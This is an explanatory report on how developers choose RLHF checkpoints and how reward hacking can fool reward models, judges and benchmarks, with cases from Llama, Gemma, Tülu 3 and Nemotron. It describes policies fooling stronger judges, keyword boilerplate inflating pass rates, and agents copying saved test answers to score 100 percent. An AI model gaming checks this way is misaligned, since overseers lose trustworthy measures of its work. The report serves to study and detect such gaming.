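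For individual users' preferences, reward models' benchmark scores were only weakly linked to their performance in use, even for best-of-n selection. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks ranked reward models with how well those models performed in use. The rank correlations were 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-n selection and 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO, and the study's own benchmark had the highest in both cases. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. If there were only six, none of the correlations is distinguishable from chance.

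A more accurate reward model can still help. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), using a better reward model with existing training methods improved the results, although the study warns that too much optimization could undo the gain. Developers also still rely on accuracy tests. *WildReward* (2026) evaluates its new reward models on four benchmarks, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, and also uses them to train a policy with DPO.

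Malik and colleagues recommend that developers using PPO copy the training recipe of the top-ranked reward model in their own setup, starting from a model related to the policy, rather than download the reward model itself. This takes more work than choosing from a leaderboard, and the developer still has to train a policy to find out whether the new reward model is any better.

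## Choosing which checkpoint to release

A training run produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Developers usually make several runs with different settings and must choose which of the resulting models to release. The easiest way to compare them is by the reward model's score, which training has already produced, but a policy that exploits its reward model will also score well.

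### Why the training score favors late checkpoints

Training raises the reward score by design, so late checkpoints tend to score highest whether or not their answers are better. The table shows an invented run in which quality peaks at step 300. The reward model used in training increasingly overrates the answers, and two other reward models share part of that error.

| Step | True quality | Reward model used in training | Reward model with half the error | Reward model with three quarters of the error |
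|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 56 | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| 300 | 58 | 66 | 62 | 64 |
| 400 | 54 | 74 | 64 | 69 |
| 500 | 47 | 79 | 63 | 71 |

A developer who relied on the training score would release step 500, which is worse than step 100. Testing on new prompts can reveal that a policy has memorized its training prompts, but it would not help here if the same reward model did the scoring, because that model would overrate padded answers on the new prompts too.

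Comparing runs by score has a similar problem. A run with a weaker KL penalty can usually score higher, so a developer who chooses settings by score will tend to pick the ones that leave the most room for reward hacking.

### Llama 2's second reward model

At each stage from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, Meta used its latest reward models to make a first selection among several variants of Llama 2-Chat, which was cheaper and faster than asking people. Human raters checked the major versions later.

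Touvron and colleagues supported this approach with the test in which reward scores rose with human quality ratings. But scores that are accurate on average can still mislead a developer about a policy trained to maximize them.

The researchers recognized the risk and cited Goodhart's law. To check that their measure did not diverge from human preferences, they also scored the models with a more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. They had "not yet observed any such divergence".

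A second reward model can only reveal errors that it doesn't share with the first. Meta trained its main reward models partly on public preference data too, so they probably had some examples in common with the second one. Touvron and colleagues don't say which model the second reward model started from, so it may also have shared weaknesses from pretraining with the main ones.

In the invented run, scores from the reward model with three quarters of the error keep rising to the end, so a developer would get no warning. Scores from the one with half the error fall by only one point after step 400, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. Meta published no scores, so its second reward model could have behaved like either one.

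*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows that even an automatic judge from another model family can share the error. Researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on school maths problems, using the model's own judgments as the reward. The judge did not see the correct answers. In the first of five runs, the share of solutions it accepted rose from 65.2 to 81.3 percent, while the share that were correct went from 24.2 to 23.4 percent.

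The researchers then showed the solutions to a small Qwen3 model that had played no part in the training. It accepted 34.5 percent of the wrong solutions the policy produced before training and 61.7 percent of those produced afterwards. A developer using this model as an independent check would have concluded that the policy had improved.

This did not happen every time. The original judge's acceptance rate rose substantially in three of the five runs. In one of the other two, the Qwen3 judge accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions after training. Bukharin and colleagues had also found that attacks on one Nemotron reward model failed on another. A second reward model is therefore useful, but Meta's finding mainly makes it less likely that Llama 2-Chat exploited flaws specific to Meta's own reward models.

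A verifier that solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution was much harder to exploit than other judges, because the solution could not influence its answer. It accepted only about 0.5 percent of wrong solutions, both before and after training. This method works for problems with one correct answer, but not for requests such as writing a wedding speech.

### Llama 2 against ChatGPT

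Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT using three kinds of judge.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | 1,586 for safety, 584 for helpfulness | Above 50% on both after RLHF-V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same prompts | Above 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters | About 4,200 for helpfulness | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that their own reward models might favor Llama 2-Chat, so they also used GPT-4 as a more neutral judge. As they expected, Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller under GPT-4. It was smaller still in the human evaluation, where Llama 2-Chat won 52.6 percent of the verdicts when ties are excluded, as they were in the main GPT-4 comparison.

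The lead therefore shrank as the judge became less closely tied to training, as one would expect if the policy had overfit to its reward model. But the gap between GPT-4 and the human raters could come from differences in their prompts alone. The human raters saw no coding or reasoning prompts, and more than half of their prompts were multi-turn conversations.

Three people rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good, as in the comparison with ChatGPT. Checkpoints from the same run are often closer in quality than two companies' models, so raters would probably agree even less when comparing checkpoints.

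Adding raters helps with careless or idiosyncratic judgments, but not with tastes that most people share. On some factual questions where both models were right, the raters preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style. But its win rate showed no trend with the combined length of prompt and answer, so a simple preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the human evaluation result.

The system prompt also affected the result. Meta had given ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, a set of standing instructions on being helpful and safe. When Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt and repeated the comparison, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36 to 44 percent. That change is larger than the sampling margin of error, which is about 1.5 points with about 4,200 prompts. System prompts are less of a problem when choosing among checkpoints, because a developer can give all of them the same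 instructions.

Meta's comparisons of each new model version with its predecessor during data collection were more relevant to choosing a checkpoint for release, but Touvron and colleagues give no win rates from them.

### An automatic judge for Gemma

Google DeepMind used a more capable model as an outside judge earlier in the process, to help tune the training settings for the first Gemma models. This is one of the few cases where a developer named reward hacking as a reason for how it chose among models.

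*Gemma* describes the procedure in most detail for the SFT stage, where Google DeepMind used it to choose the training data:

1. The model under test and a baseline model answered the same held-out prompts.
2. Google DeepMind put each pair of answers in random order.
3. A larger model chose the better answer, with the help of written criteria and step-by-step reasoning.

It built separate prompt sets for instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. During RLHF, it again compared models with baselines side by side.

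The judge was a plausible defence against reward hacking because it did not supply the reward. Google DeepMind could reject a setting that raised the reward score but lost more comparisons than another. However, the company doesn't report how often the judge and the reward model disagreed, or whether it ever rejected a setting because of the judge.

Human raters evaluated only the final release candidates, comparing them with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct. The published win rates are for Gemma 1.1, an updated version, and count each tie as half a win.

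| Model | Prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Instruction following | 61.2% | 59.3–63.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Safety | 63.5% | 60.7–66.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | Instruction following | 45.0% | 43.1–46.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | Safety | 60.1% | 57.3–62.8% |

The intervals are probably too narrow. Google DeepMind used about 1,000 prompts for instruction following and 400 for safety. With one rating per prompt, the 7B model's margins would be nearly 3 points for instruction following and about 4 for safety. The reported margins are less than 2 and less than 3, so Google DeepMind seems to have counted several ratings of the same prompt as independent.

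Even with wider intervals, the 7B Gemma model clearly beat Mistral's. But the raters didn't compare Gemma with an earlier checkpoint or with a version tuned without the automatic judge. It could have gotten worse late in training and still beaten Mistral's model, so these results don't show whether the judge reduced reward hacking.

### How reliable automatic judges are

Using a judge to choose among a few dozen models is much less likely to exploit its weaknesses than training a policy on its scores. The policy never receives the judge's scores, so it can't learn directly from them. But behavior the policy learned because it raised the reward model's scores can also raise the judge's, as happened with the Qwen3 judge.

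A more capable judge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges that reason before deciding produced better policies than judges that don't. But with enough training, even a policy as small as Llama 3.1 8B learned to give answers that fooled much stronger judges, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The Gemma judge was also larger than the policy and reasoned step by step, but it may still have missed exploitation.

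A judge's strength seems to affect how quickly policies exploit it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies tended to exploit weaker judges faster than stronger ones from the same model family. Policy size had no consistent effect.

A judge can also look more accurate than it is if a developer has tuned it on a small sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune its instructions, but only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54.

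The same study used a program to rewrite an AI system's instructions to raise its score. The program found that one judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and made the system wrap every explanation in boilerplate containing them. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The program changed only the instructions, so trying out different prompts and keeping the best can exploit a judge without any training.

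Nvidia tested automatic judges while building preference data for Nemotron-4 340B. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, a language model asked to choose the better answer was right only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nvidia's reward model scored 87 percent, so the company switched to it for labeling. Using the reward model to choose a checkpoint would have been riskier than using the language model, because the policy had trained on the reward model's preferences.

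### Development benchmarks for Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI used benchmarks to select the final Tülu 3 models. During the last training stage, which used verifiable rewards, it tested the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and the 70-billion-parameter model every 40 steps. It picked the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint that did best overall on MATH and IFEval. For all three model sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), it released a checkpoint from before the end of the run.

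Stopping early limits overoptimization of any kind, though the institute doesn't describe it as a defence against reward hacking. The institute had already seen overoptimization in its tests of the KL penalty.

MATH and IFEval are not independent of the reward, however, because the training used similar kinds of prompts. An answer like the five empty paragraphs could pass both the training check and the benchmark check. The institute also tracked other skills, including knowledge, coding and safety, which could reveal damage that the two main benchmarks missed.

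Testing many checkpoints creates a further problem, because the highest score is probably inflated by chance. The planned run for the 70-billion-parameter model was about 625 steps, enough to test 15 checkpoints. If all 15 were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would score about 0.9 points above the average. The real effect is probably smaller, because scores from the same run tend to rise and fall together. But selection alone could still explain the released model's gain from this stage, which was only 0.1 points in its overall average.

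The institute reduced this risk by reserving a second group of benchmarks for the finished models. These included IFEval-OOD, which has new constraints, and harder tests of knowledge and programming. Because the institute didn't use these benchmarks to choose a checkpoint, their results are a fairer measure of the chosen model.

Scoring errors in benchmarks can also favor one checkpoint over another. The institute found that models often solved a MATH problem but wrote the answer in an unexpected format, which the scoring program marked as wrong. Accepting more formats raised some scores by up to 10 points. Under the stricter scoring, a checkpoint could have looked much better at mathematics merely because it had learned the expected format.

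Agents, which can use tools such as a file browser, may not need to solve the problems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents found saved results from earlier tests and copied the answers. They scored 100 percent on six sets of tasks, compared with 35 to 89 percent without access to the files. The researchers noticed because the agents also passed a test case that was impossible to pass honestly.

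### Iteration 29 of Rufus-Air

Chang and colleagues identify the checkpoint they released as Rufus-Air as iteration 29 of the RLHF run. They also plot the run's training reward, the average answer length, and a reward score, calculated every five steps, on prompts from the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2.

The Arena-Hard prompts were not in the training set, but the same Skywork reward model produced both the score and the training reward. The score could show whether the policy's gains carried over to new prompts, but not whether the reward model was overrating its answers. The plot of answer length was more useful for detecting overrating, since it could reveal padding even if the reward model gave padded answers high scores.

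Chang and colleagues give no rule for choosing iteration 29. It may have had the best benchmark results, or they may have stopped when answers reached a suitable length. They call the reward scores noisy and warn that a higher score does not always mean a better answer, which suggests they did not simply choose the checkpoint with the highest score.

The team's best evidence that the chosen checkpoint had improved is its higher win rate on Arena-Hard v2 after RLHF. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which had not supplied the reward. However, it was the only judge for this benchmark, and the team had monitored results on the same prompts during training. A second judge and new prompts would have made the test stronger.

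The Rufus-Air results also show how noisy benchmarks can be. One checkpoint from an earlier stage scored 71.1 percent on the science test GPQA in one evaluation and 73.4 percent in another. The mathematics test AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. A developer who chose between two checkpoints because of a two-point lead on either test could easily be choosing at random.

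### Human evaluation of Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

For Llama 3, Meta collected about 7,000 prompts for human evaluation and withheld them from the teams developing the model so nobody could tune the model to them. Annotators compared the 405-billion-parameter model's answers with those of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta counted a win only if an annotator rated an answer "better" or "much better", which excluded near-ties, where people agree least.

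Llama 3 did about as well as GPT-4 and had mixed results against the other two. These comparisons describe the finished model, and Meta doesn't say that it used them to choose a checkpoint. Between training rounds, Meta usually generated new data with the "best performing" checkpoint so far, or with the best one for a particular skill such as coding, but it doesn't say how it measured performance. Meta also averaged the parameters of several models at each stage, so the released model was not necessarily a checkpoint from a single run.

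Meta was more specific about the version of Llama 3 that handles images. It used human ratings to confirm that training was helping, and in every round raters preferred the DPO model to the SFT model it started from. In a final stage of training on a small, carefully selected dataset, Meta chose checkpoints "purely based on benchmarks" to make sure the model kept its abilities.

Meta also observed that tone, structure and verbosity strongly influenced the human ratings of Llama 3, and said it was optimizing for those factors. Users may well care about tone, so an improvement in tone can be real. But these are also the features a policy is most likely to exploit, and human raters who are impressed by them won't notice that the reward model overrated responses for the same reason.

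In Nvidia's human evaluation of Nemotron-4 340B, annotators rated helpfulness and truthfulness, and also recorded whether each answer was too short, too long or about right. Nvidia found that this helped separate their preferences about length from their judgment of quality. The annotators considered 20.1 percent of Nemotron-4's answers too long, compared with 25.7 percent of GPT-4's. This is better evidence against padding than a win rate alone, although Nvidia doesn't give the same figures for the model before preference training.

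The evaluation used only 136 prompts and made 408 comparisons, three per prompt. Nemotron-4 won 28.2 percent of the comparisons with GPT-4, tied 46.6 percent and lost 25.2 percent, which corresponds to 115 wins, 190 ties and 103 losses. A lead of 12 wins is well within what chance would produce, so the result supports Nvidia's description of the models as comparable. An evaluation this small could not have separated two similar checkpoints.

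Nvidia reports human ratings only for the final model. It tracked the earlier stages with automatic benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers. Nvidia found that 13 of MT-Bench's 30 reference answers for reasoning, maths and coding were wrong. Correcting them lowered models' scores by an average of 0.8 points on the ten-point scale. By comparison, the model Nvidia released, from the third round of RPO, scored just 0.09 points below the one from the second round.

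### The cost of asking people

Human raters are the best available check on a reward model trained to predict human preferences, but using them for every checkpoint takes a lot of work. A developer needs about 2,400 comparisons, not counting ties, to distinguish a 52 percent win rate from an even split with 95 percent confidence. Testing 15 checkpoints against the same baseline would take about 36,000 comparisons, or 108,000 ratings if three people judge each one.

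Meta could have done this, but it would have been expensive. In the last week of data collection for Llama 2, its annotators made more than twice that many comparisons. Those comparisons also improved the reward model, whereas ratings used to choose a checkpoint would have to stay out of the training data to remain a fair test. Most smaller developers could not afford to collect either kind of data.

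An automatic judge can make the same number of comparisons much faster and at far lower cost. More prompts reduce the noise in its results, but not its bias. In the invented run, a judge with half the reward model's error would choose step 400 over step 300 no matter how many prompts the developer used.

Meta and Google DeepMind both combined the two, using automatic scores to narrow the choice and human raters for the most important versions. This works only if a good model passes the first selection. If the automatic judge in the invented run selected only steps 400 and 500, raters would correctly prefer step 400 but never learn that step 300 was better. Including an earlier checkpoint in the human evaluation would take only a few thousand more comparisons, and could reveal that the policy had been getting worse while its score rose.
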